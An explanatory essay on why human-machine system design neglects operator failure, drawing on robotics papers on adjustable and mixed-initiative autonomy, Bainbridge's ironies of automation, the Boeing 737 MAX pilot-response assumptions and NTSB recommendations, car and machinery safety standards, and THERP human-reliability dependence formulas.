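# Why human-machine systems neglect operator failure, and how design can treat human and robot alike

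## What the asymmetry between operator and robot is

In a human-machine system, a person and a machine work on the same task and each controls part of it. Examples include a pilot and an autopilot, a driver and an automated car, and a technician and a remote robot. Engineers call the person the operator. The operator may steer the machine directly, watch it work, or wait for it to signal that it needs help. Here "robot" means the machine, even when it is an autopilot. The robot senses, decides and acts on its own at least part of the time.

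Both the operator and the robot can fail, but designers tend to study the robot's failures closely and build defences against them. They study the operator's failures much less, and often count on the operator to rescue the robot. Operator failure covers any time the operator does not do what the system needs, whether because of an error, a lapse of attention, absence, sudden illness or a deliberate act of harm. Catherine Tessier of Onera, the French aerospace laboratory, and Frédéric Dehais of ISAE, an aeronautical institute in Toulouse, described this asymmetry in papers published between 2008 and 2012, the earlier ones with Stéphane Mercier as first author.

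### A search robot and its distant operator

*Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2008) describes a mission planned for trials with real vehicles, in which a small ground vehicle looks for fires that have just started around a factory. The vehicle has to establish each fire's location, size and development so that someone can put it out quickly. The ground near the start is mapped, but the area beyond is partly unknown and has few, narrow ways in. A spreading fire may also block the known paths. The operator sits at a ground station and can see neither the vehicle nor the terrain.

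| | Robot | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Senses | Its position and motion (GPS, inertial sensors, odometry); nearby obstacles (ultrasound); the scene ahead (camera) | The camera picture and whatever else the robot sends back |
| Decides | How to follow its waypoints, how to get round an obstacle, when to revise its plan | Whether to correct the robot, improve on its plan or change it to taste |
| Controls | Heading and speed while it drives itself | The same heading and speed after taking manual control |

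Heading and speed appear in both columns. *Premières pistes pour l'autonomie adaptative sans niveaux* (2008), a companion paper in French by the same three researchers, gives an example of what can happen when both can control them. The robot is driving to a point when its ultrasonic sensors detect an obstacle. It changes its route, starts to go round and informs the operator. The operator, whose camera has a longer range, notices more obstacles beyond the first, takes manual control and steers round the other side. The robot checks the new heading, detects no danger and revises its plan with the operator as driver. If the radio link then breaks, the robot resumes driving.

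The operator and robot in this example differ in situation awareness, which means an agent's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Tessier and Dehais take the term from a 1995 theory by the engineer Mica Endsley. The robot's awareness stops at the first obstacle and the operator's extends past it, so the operator is right to step in. If the operator had misread the situation and steered towards a wall, the robot's check on the new heading would have been the only protection. Most designs that Mercier and colleagues reviewed had no such check, and the robot accepted the operator's inputs "as they are".

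The paper's own plan for the fire search shows how easily operator failure is overlooked. It lists the hazards that may impair the mission: a broken link, obstacles and moving fires, loss of GPS, and failed sensors. It does not list an operator who misreads the screen or leaves the desk. A later table does allow for operators who give physically unworkable orders or who violate procedures, "deliberately or not".

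### Levels of automation

The usual way to describe who does what in such a system is a scale of levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a scale with ten:

- At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
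- At levels 2 to 4 the computer works out the options, then recommends one, then selects one, and the person remains free to ignore it.
- At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time.
- At levels 7 to 9 the computer does the job and reports afterwards: always at level 7, on request at level 8, and at level 9 only if it decides that the person should know.
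- At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

The scale measures how much the computer does, but not how well the person does the rest. Approval at level 5 and the veto at level 6 protect the mission only if the operator is at the desk, has understood the proposal and judges it correctly. If the operator approves everything by habit, a system nominally at level 5 operates somewhere near level 7.

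Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, object to level schemes for other reasons. Each level fixes the roles of both agents, a few levels cannot cover the variety of situations in a mission, and the schemes give no rules for moving between levels. Some of these objections go beyond what the 1978 scale was meant to do. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, its inventors wanted to counter the popular idea that a system is either automated or not, and never meant the scale to guide design.

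Some researchers who worked with levels of automation did consider the operator's performance. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, start from the problem that a person who only monitors a machine, or only accepts and rejects its actions, is outside the control loop. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored different levels in a control task, following proposals that intermediate levels would keep the operator involved and so improve situation awareness. In that research, the operator's performance depends on the design. Much of the robotics literature adopted the levels but left out this dependence.

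### Who may change the level

Tessier and Dehais distinguish three ways for a robot to move between levels of autonomy, based on who initiates the change. Each relies on a different assumption about the operator.

In adjustable autonomy, only the operator can change how autonomous the robot is. The operator can analyse the situation, anticipate trouble and take over at will. This arrangement depends on the operator noticing when a change is necessary and choosing the right one in time. Tessier and Dehais note that performance may fall when the operator reacts too slowly or wrongly. The robot cannot compensate, because it cannot raise its own autonomy when the operator has stopped paying attention.

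In adaptive autonomy, the robot decides when to carry on alone and when to ask for help. This can make reactions faster, and it lets designers define exactly how the robot behaves in situations they have identified in advance. But the operator cannot step in on seeing the robot go wrong, and is allowed to do only what the robot expects. The operator also has to be available when the robot asks for help, and has to respond correctly. Current work still uses this pattern. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) describes a system in which a large language model divides a user's instruction into tasks for robots. When an action fails, the robot calls a remote operator, who resolves the problem and reports back, and the language model updates its plan and resumes. The model would update its plan from a wrong report just as it would from a correct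 one.

Under mixed initiative, either agent may change who controls what. Tessier and Dehais favour this arrangement, though they caution that it needs careful tuning. It assumes the least about the operator, because the robot can act when the operator does not. But it leaves open who prevails when the two disagree, which the other two arrangements settle by rule. One scheme in Tessier and Dehais's review let robots and people hand decisions to each other and compare their answers, which exposes disagreements, but its designers did not say who should prevail. A robot with no information about the operator's condition has little basis for deciding. If it always yields, the operator's mistakes take effect just as they do under adjustable autonomy.

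### The claim and its wording

The claim first appeared as a remark at the end of a literature review in the fire-search paper of 2008, where Mercier and colleagues wrote that designers often neglect the fact that the operator "also is fallible". Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2010) repeated the sentence word for word in *Authority management in human-robot systems*. The French paper of 2008 more bluntly called the relation between operator and robot "très dissymétrique", very asymmetrical, because the usual approaches treat the operator purely as the recourse when something goes wrong. By 2012 the remark had become central to the argument. Tessier and Dehais called the relationship "dissymmetric" because designers often neglect the operator's failures, and wrote that the literature often considers the operator "an infallible resort".

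An operator generally knows something about what the robot can do, what state it is in and what it may do next, even if some of this is mistaken. A robot that shares the initiative would need a similar model of the operator's capacities and present state. Tessier and Dehais found that such models hardly existed. They proposed asking which agent has authority over each resource, such as steering, at a given moment, instead of asking how autonomous the robot is, which concerns only one agent.

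The papers base this claim on a reading of more than a dozen schemes for varying a robot's autonomy. They do not count how many designs omit operator failure, and they claim only that designs often do. They also report exceptions. A few robots carried models of the tasks that the operator could perform, which let them plan for both agents and follow the operator's progress, and some newer projects fed eye-tracking or physiological data to the machine. Such exceptions have a longer history outside robotics. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human automation interaction research*, trace the origins of automation that adapts itself and of methods for classifying the operator's functional state.

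Robotics researchers did study one form of operator failure, in which the operator is unavailable. They used the confusing term "neglect" for the time a robot spends without its operator, because of communication delays or because the operator is absent or busy, and measured how fast the robot's performance declined as neglect grew. They concluded that regular human intervention improves performance, which is true on average but is of little use for understanding an operator who is present and wrong.

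### Three degrees of neglect

"Neglect" in the sense of the asymmetry claim can mean several things, and some notation helps to keep them apart. Let R be the event that the robot fails, and O the event that the operator then fails to put the matter right. The probability that both happen is

P(R and O) = P(R) × P(O | R),

where P(O | R) is the probability of O in the cases where R has already occurred. Designs differ in what they put in for that last term.

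The designer analyses R but leaves out operator failure, which amounts to setting P(O | R) to zero. A design can do this for one step and not for another. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), the experimenters gave the robot an estimate of a bolt's position that was off by about four centimetres. They planned for an operator failure by assuming that the operator would miss the fault when checking the estimate. Once the fault came to light during the movement, the operator stopped the robot, took manual control and finished the coupling. The experimenters acknowledge that these trials give no insight into how effective such manual intervention is. The trials show that the system gives the operator the tools to recover, but not how often an operator would fail with them.

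A designer may treat **operator failure as a fixed small number**, the same for every operator and in all conditions. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that people sometimes informally put human performance at 95% for a given task, and asks whether that is realistic. A more careful variant uses past success rates. One project that the Toulouse researchers reviewed, on simulated assembly in space, assigned each task to the robot or the operator according to statistics on which did it better. The researchers objected that such statistics lump very different situations together. The statistics also lump different operators together, and *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studies how an operator's expertise affects intervention in simulated missions.

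A designer may estimate the operator's reliability carefully, allowing for training, workload and display quality, but still wrongly treat operator failure as independent of robot failure by measuring it only in ordinary operation. The analysis then uses P(O), the probability that the operator fails, where it needs P(O | R), the probability that the operator fails given that the robot has failed. The two failures are rarely independent. A degraded radio link can impair both the robot's navigation and the operator's view, and a failed robot leaves the operator with a harder task than the one used to measure their reliability. This neglect is difficult to spot because the analysis includes a figure for human failure, and that figure may be accurate for the conditions in which it was collected.

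On paper, civil aviation guards against all of this. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US aviation regulator's guidance on analysing the safety of airplane systems, lets a manufacturer count the crew's response as mitigating a failure in some cases, but not as a substitute for sound design. The manufacturer should also work out what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and consider conditions such as smoke or interrupted communication that could impair the crew's ability to cope. The guidance includes errors in flightcrew operations among the possible common causes of several failures at once. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), an industry method from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, examines what a crew might wrongly do or omit. For certification, it covers a qualified crew on the flight deck and leaves pilots who have lost consciousness or intend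 harm to other analyses.

So the claim is too strong if it means that engineers everywhere ignore operator failure. It fits best where a robot's designers have no such rules to satisfy, and where the operator's role is to step in after the robot fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies

An engineer might still object that the profession talks about little except human error, and that much automation exists to eliminate it. This is fair, and the 2026 paper on error recovery says of robots for safety-critical work that "we hope to be able to engineer away human error". It seems odd to accuse people with this ambition of believing that operators are infallible.

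In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already explained how designers come to hold both attitudes, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She wrote that the designer may see the operator as "unreliable and inefficient" and try to eliminate them from the system. One irony is that the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The other is that the designer still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. These tasks are "an arbitrary collection", not chosen to suit people's abilities, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

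Most of the work left to the operator is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge shows that automation damages the operator's ability to do either. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people retain and develop it by using it. An operator also needs to know the plant's current state. In manually run plants, she notes, operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone who has to take over in an emergency starts with minimal information. Takeover also calls for more skill than average, because it usually means that something is wrong with the process.

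Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She also calls it an "impossible task" to monitor a computer that is there because it decides better and faster than a person. The person cannot check its decisions in real time and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

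The asymmetry concerns the work that automation leaves to the operator, whereas discussions of human error mostly concern the work it takes away. A designer can cite the operator's mistakes as the reason to automate routine control, then rely on the same operator to handle every fault the automation cannot, without noticing that the argument for automating undermines this plan.

Some designers address operator error in the tasks left to people. *A Bilateral Teleoperation Framework for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) concerns a robot hand that a person guides directly. In its experiments, careful design could not remove the errors caused by imperfect hand tracking, delay and human variability, and the paper recommends shared control, in which the machine adds constraints suited to the task while the person stays in charge. That operator is always at the controls, and has current knowledge of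 the task and recent practice at it. The operator Bainbridge worried about has neither, and better automation leaves even fewer chances to practise. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

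## Why design leaves operator failures out

Bainbridge explained how designers can distrust operators and still depend on them. Analyses also omit operator failure for other reasons, even when individual engineers foresee it. Evidence of many of these reasons appears in the records of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

### No model of the operator

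An engineer who doubts a sensor can test many units, order a better one or fit a second, but has little control over the operator, whom another company usually hires and trains. Tessier and Dehais describe the human agent as "hardly controllable" and add that no model of human decision processes is available. Without one, a designer cannot predict an operator's actions the way they can predict a valve's response.

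Aviation lacks such a model too, despite decades of research on pilots. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating the likelihood of human error in operating a particular design. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cited that finding in its report on the MAX, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019, ASR-19-01). *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a literature review for the FAA by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), still listed checking manufacturers' assumed response times and error rates as a research gap. Published figures are of limited help because the more specific a finding is, such as the number of seconds pilots need in one situation, the less it applies to other situations.

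Engineers normally handle an unknown by assuming something unfavourable, so ignorance alone does not explain why designs leave out operator failure. The FAA asks manufacturers to build extra conservatism into the analysis or the design when they cannot validate an assumption that is critical to a safety analysis. If a manufacturer does not know how quickly pilots will respond, that would mean assuming a slow response, but Boeing assumed a fast one, and FAA guidance supported the assumption.

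### Descriptions that stop at the machine

Sheridan and Verplank's scale measures what the computer does, and later schemes for scoring autonomy kept that focus. One of them, ALFUS, which Tessier and Dehais discuss, combines scores for mission complexity, environmental complexity and the robot's independence from people. It accounts for the operator only by how much the robot needs one. A robot that calls for help once a day scores as more independent than one that calls every ten minutes, whether or not the operator responds competently.

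Tessier and Dehais also give three reasons why robots need human supervision in practice: algorithms cannot cope with unknown situations, a person must make some decisions (as in military operations), and the operator must be able to take over from the algorithms. Because of the first, the operator has to step in during the situations the designers understood least, and a score for the robot's independence does not measure what happens then.

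The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, describes a similar gap in aircraft certification. When a manufacturer modifies an existing aircraft, the FAA decides whether the change is substantial enough to need a new type certificate. Its guidance concentrated on large structural changes and did not count changes to software or the crew's role as substantial. Boeing presented the MAX's changes one by one and did several of its risk analyses mostly on individual subsystems. Nobody singled out the new flight-control software for extra human factors scrutiny, so nobody designed human factors test cases for it. The panel recommended risk analyses of the whole aircraft, with the flight crew as part of the system.

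### Credit for a correct response

Safety rules also let designers count on the operator explicitly. To certify an airliner, the manufacturer lists the ways its systems can fail and rates each failure's effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be. By the FAA's current figures, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in ten million and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.

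Counting on the crew to correct a failure can lower the failure's rating. The FAA's 2024 guidance lets the manufacturer do this when the correction needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks. If the signs of the failure are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume the crew will correct the failure. In the notation introduced earlier, this assumption sets P(O | R) to zero.

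It is reasonable to give pilots some credit, because they do correct failures. If designers could never rely on them, every fault that a pilot can fix with a switch would need another automatic system, which could itself fail. But the credit can be very large. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the most a "major" rating allows, and destroys the aircraft whenever the crew fails to correct it. To keep losses to one in a billion flight hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 could fail to correct it. The manufacturer does not have to demonstrate any such figure, because the FAA considers it infeasible to quantify crew error.

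The assumed speed of response has just as little evidence behind it. Under FAA guidance for test flights, pilots wait a set time before they begin to recover from a malfunction, often one second to recognise it and three more to react. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. The panel found no studies to support the figures. It traced the three seconds to a time decades ago when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and noted that manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

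The studies that the panel did find suggested that pilots take longer to respond than the guidance assumes. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even for events they expected. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, whereas a pilot on a passenger flight doesn't expect a fault.

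### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they can push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down whenever its sensor reported too high an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Separate cutout switches disconnected the electric trim. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

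Boeing did consider that MCAS might act when it should not. The company told the NTSB that, following FAA guidance, it had made four assumptions about the crew:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
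- The crew follows the procedures that it has learned by heart.

Under the convention that a pilot responds in four seconds, a stabilizer moving at 0.27 degrees per second would travel a little over one degree before the response. Boeing expected the pilot to overcome this without difficulty. The first automatic inputs on the two accident flights lasted nine and ten seconds, long enough to move the stabilizer roughly two and a half degrees.

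With these assumptions Boeing rated an uncommanded activation as "major" in normal flight. That rating was too low to require redundant features such as a second sensor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote this report, and its tone is that of a prosecution, but it rests on internal Boeing documents. They show how far the rating depended on the pilot:

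| Flight condition | Pilot's response | Boeing's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | Immediate | Major |
| A progressively tightening turn | About 4 seconds, with training and teamwork | Hazardous |
| The same kind of turn | More than 10 seconds | Catastrophic |

The last two rows differ only in the pilot's response. They trace to simulator sessions in 2012, in which one Boeing test pilot recovered in about four seconds and another took more than ten. A Boeing engineer then asked colleagues whether to raise the rating to catastrophic "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The sessions showed that a professional who knew the aircraft could respond slowly, though two pilots are far too few to estimate how often crews would.

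Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no sign that anyone passed it to the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee's staff that he learned of the finding only while preparing for his interview with them. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

The simulator tests behind the "major" rating were also weak because they left out the false sensor reading that would activate MCAS in service. Boeing's testers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and noticed the nose drop. As the NTSB points out, the tests left out the other effects of a false reading, including a stick shaker (a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall) and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and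 altitude readings disagreed. Boeing needed to know how pilots would respond to the stabilizer movement together with the failure that causes it, but had tested only the movement.

Boeing's engineers knew about some of these side effects. At a meeting in June 2016, they discussed what would happen if a sensor wrongly reported a high angle. According to the minutes, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published, they saw no need for a redesign because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting and MCAS was "small in comparison". But those other reactions competed for the pilots' attention.

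#### What the crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft left the runway, and the first officer had to ask air traffic control for its altitude and later its speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then kept the flaps extended for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few inputs, which they only partly countered.

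The Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a larger sensor error, about 59 degrees, and an additional Master Caution alert. They got further with the procedure Boeing expected. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold level flight. The flight recorder captured two short electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, so the switches were probably back on. MCAS then acted once more and the aircraft dived.

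Boeing treated the expected pilot response as certain and immediate, but it worked only once, and after a delay. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, in the same aircraft with the same fault, a different crew noticed the automatic trimming, used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain used the switches only after several MCAS inputs, then briefly turned the trim back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. According to the NTSB, the crews responded differently on all three flights, and none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

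#### The seven recommendations

The NTSB addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to reassess the MAX wherever it had assumed immediate and correct pilot action, taking in every alert that might accompany the fault, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same of the manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners.
3. Tell other countries' regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to check their own processes.
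4. Develop sound methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into the rules, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots clearly what has failed and what to do first.
7. Require such tools on airliners.

The second recommendation extends well beyond Boeing because the assumptions were standard across Boeing's models and consistent with FAA guidance, so other aircraft could have the same weakness. The NTSB's chairman told the US Senate that Indonesia's investigators had repeated all seven recommendations in their final report on the Lion Air crash (Sumwalt, 2019, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*).

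### What the FAA has changed since

The first changes were to the MAX itself. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) listed safety issues including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the trim. The redesigned software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and leaves the pilots able to overcome it with the column. All three changes make the aircraft depend less on a perfect response from the crew.

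The wider process has changed more slowly. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to integrate human factors further into its regulatory work. The Act also set a deadline after which new airliners would need an alerting system that helps the crew prioritise its actions, similar to what the NTSB had requested in its last two recommendations. Two years later Congress exempted the remaining MAX models from the deadline, provided Boeing improved their warnings in other ways.

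In August 2024 the FAA revised its main rule on system safety and replaced the 1988 guidance that Boeing had followed. The FAA now asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise the signs of a failure, and that the necessary action has a reasonable chance of success in the time available. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and in complex cases may need to confirm the result in a simulator or in flight. If the crew may not respond in time, the manufacturer must work out which tasks or systems to modify. The FAA also recognises that the number of simultaneous failures can affect how well a crew performs, a factor that Boeing's simulator tests had left out.

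These changes partly meet the fifth recommendation. The fourth is less clearly met. The NTSB thought better methods had probably appeared since the 2002 study, but in 2024 the FAA still held that it wasn't feasible to put a probability on crew error, although the nuclear industry has long used human reliability analysis to do so. Manufacturers instead use structured judgement, as in the GAMA method. A manufacturer that applied the new guidance honestly would probably have caught the problem with MCAS, but one that judged the signs "recognizable" too readily could still take the full credit.

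### Responsibility as a substitute for design

Boeing's fourth assumption, in its original wording, was that crew memory procedures "shall be followed", which states a duty. A duty establishes what the crew ought to do and whom to hold responsible if they do not, but not how often they will do it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the result of this confusion in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. According to the French investigators, blocked airspeed probes on that flight set off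 a series of messages that did not let the crew diagnose the problem quickly.

Official vocabulary encourages this. The FAA's handbook for pilots, which the NTSB quotes, defines "pilot error" as a pilot's action or decision that caused or contributed to an accident, including a failure to make the correct decision. By that definition, whenever a machine fails and the pilot does not prevent the accident, it can be recorded as pilot error. The remedy is then more training or a clearer manual, which the airline is responsible for, and the designer's assumption remains unchanged. Legal duties of human oversight can have the same effect if they name a responsible person without ensuring that the person can do the job.

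The first official response to the Lion Air crash followed this pattern. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision describing the symptoms of a false sensor reading and instructing crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off. This was a sensible emergency measure because the software fix was not ready. But it relied on the operator to make up for a fault in the machine, and the second crash happened four months later.

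Elish's argument rests on a handful of cases. They show how blame moves to the operator after an accident, but not how often designers expect this and take less care as a result. The MAX documents support a more modest version of the argument. In 2016 a Boeing engineer wrote that repeated activation was not a safety issue, "other than the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up badly out of trim. The engineer had described the accident sequence fairly well but treated it as something for the pilot to handle.

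### Rescues that leave no record

Designers might correct their assumptions if they knew how often operators fail to rescue a system. The proportion is

failed rescues ÷ (failed rescues + successful rescues),

and accident investigators mostly see the failed ones. The 2002 study found that human performance was the dominant factor in airliner accidents. That figure cannot tell a designer whether crews fail in one emergency out of ten or one out of ten thousand, because it leaves out all the emergencies that ended well.

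The safe Lion Air flight shows how a rescue can go unreported. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that sets how heavy the controls feel. In the NTSB's account, he reported neither the automatic trimming nor the use of the cutout switches. The next crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault and crashed. The details of the rescue are known largely because the aircraft's flight recorder still held the data from the earlier flight.

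Not knowing about operators' rescues can bias a designer in either direction. A designer who looks only at accidents will think operators are worse than they are, while one who sees a system run for years without an accident may conclude that it never needed rescuing or that operators always manage. Some FAA staff who evaluate new aircraft told Cardosi and colleagues that it would be useful to keep getting data on pilot performance after approval. The review recommended exploring whether the FAA could compile such data with names removed, so this was still a proposal in early 2024.

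### What car and machinery rules ask instead

Designers in other industries have to answer different questions about the person. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how common the driving situation is) and controllability (how able the driver or others involved are to avoid harm by reacting in time). An event is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of people could normally avoid the harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% could, and otherwise difficult to control or uncontrollable. For the most severe injuries in the most common situations, these three classes lead to safety levels B, C and D respectively, where D is the most demanding. Designers here also count on the driver to avoid harm, but they have to commit to a figure for each event.

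The evidence behind the figure can be slight. For the middle class, a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers cope is enough under the standard. If the true proportion of drivers who cope is p, all 20 will succeed with probability p²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.86. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that at least 86% of drivers can cope. Showing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 drivers with no failures, and showing 99% would take 299. According to the standard, testing for 99% may not be feasible, so the most generous class rests largely on judgement.

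ISO 26262 also assumes a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law. That excludes drowsy drivers and those looking at their phones, who matter most when a car does much of the driving itself. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with foreseeable misuse of automated driving functions. Engineers repeat Boeing's mistake if they test controllability by injecting a steering fault without the warnings that would accompany it, however many drivers they test.

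Machinery rules require designers to anticipate what people are likely to do wrong. The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as does the directive it replaces. This means use that departs from the instructions but follows from readily predictable human behaviour. ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, relies on the general machinery standard ISO 12100 for its risk assessment. ISO 12100's examples of such behaviour include lapses of concentration, reflex reactions when something fails, taking the easiest way through a task, and responding to pressure to keep the machine running. The designer must show that the risk assessment covers such behaviour, then reduce the risk as far as possible through the design itself, next through guards and other protective measures, and only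 then through warnings and instructions.

The regulation goes further for control systems, requiring that neither hardware and software faults nor foreseeable human error during operation lead to a hazardous situation. This comes close to treating human and machine alike. Under such a rule, Boeing would have treated a pilot's distraction by several alarms as predictable and considered a procedure only as the last remedy.

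The machinery rules were developed around workers who reach into a machine or disable a guard, and they mainly protect the person standing next to the machine. They fit less well where the operator's job is to rescue the robot. An operator who fails to answer a robot's call for help has not obviously misused anything, so a manufacturer could leave that case out of the risk assessment without clearly breaking the rules.

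## What neglect does to a safety estimate

A manufacturer who leaves the possibility that a call for help goes unanswered out of the risk assessment gets a lower estimated accident rate. The worked examples show how much lower, using simple arithmetic and illustrative numbers that don't come from a real robot.

Suppose a robot fails m times per hour, and each failure causes an accident unless the fallback operator corrects it. The operator misses a failure with probability h, which is P(O | R) in the earlier notation. The accident rate is then m × h.

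Suppose the machine fails once per 1,000 hours, so m is 0.001. If the designer assumes that the operator always copes, h is zero and so is the predicted accident rate. If the operator actually fails to cope with 1 in 100 of these failures, h is 0.01 and there is one accident per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have about 50 accidents a year where the analysis predicted none.

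Setting h to zero also hides the benefit of any improvement. In the resulting estimate, a robot that fails every ten hours is as safe as one that fails every ten thousand, because the operator rescues both every time. A clearer display for the operator appears to add no safety, because there is no risk left to reduce.

### When the two failures are linked

An h of 0.01 may be right for an operator on an ordinary day but far too low for one whose robot has just failed. The nuclear industry has a standard adjustment for linked failures, which is part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983).

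THERP starts with the probability N that a person fails a task considered alone. If the person has failed the previous task, the analyst raises N according to one of five levels of dependence, chosen by how closely the two tasks are related in function, place and time.

| Dependence | Chance of failing the second task | With N = 0.01 | Accidents per hour if m = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
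| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.00006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.00015 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.0005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The last column treats the robot's failure as the first task and the operator's rescue as the second. This is an analogy, because THERP's formulas are for successive human tasks. A person may carry a misunderstanding from one task to the next, whereas a robot and its operator fail together for other reasons, such as a bad radio link. But the rescue closely follows the robot's failure and concerns the same job, and both features lead a THERP analyst to choose a higher level of dependence. At high dependence, the operator misses about half of the robot's failures, fifty times the independent figure.

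Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas have the same form:

d + (1 − d) × N,

where d is the degree of dependence: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. However good the operator is at the task in isolation, the chance of failure never drops below d. Suppose better training cuts N from 0.01 to 0.001. With independent failures, accidents fall tenfold. With high dependence, the operator's chance of failure falls only from 0.505 to 0.5005. Reducing the dependence from high to low, perhaps by giving the operator a camera and radio link separate from the robot's, would cut it from 0.505 to 0.06 with no extra training.

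Little evidence supports the values of d. According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park have begun to estimate d from experiments in which students took a simplified reactor simulator from 2% to 50% power. They measured how often students who had failed one step also failed a later one, and compared this with an assumed base rate of 0.001.

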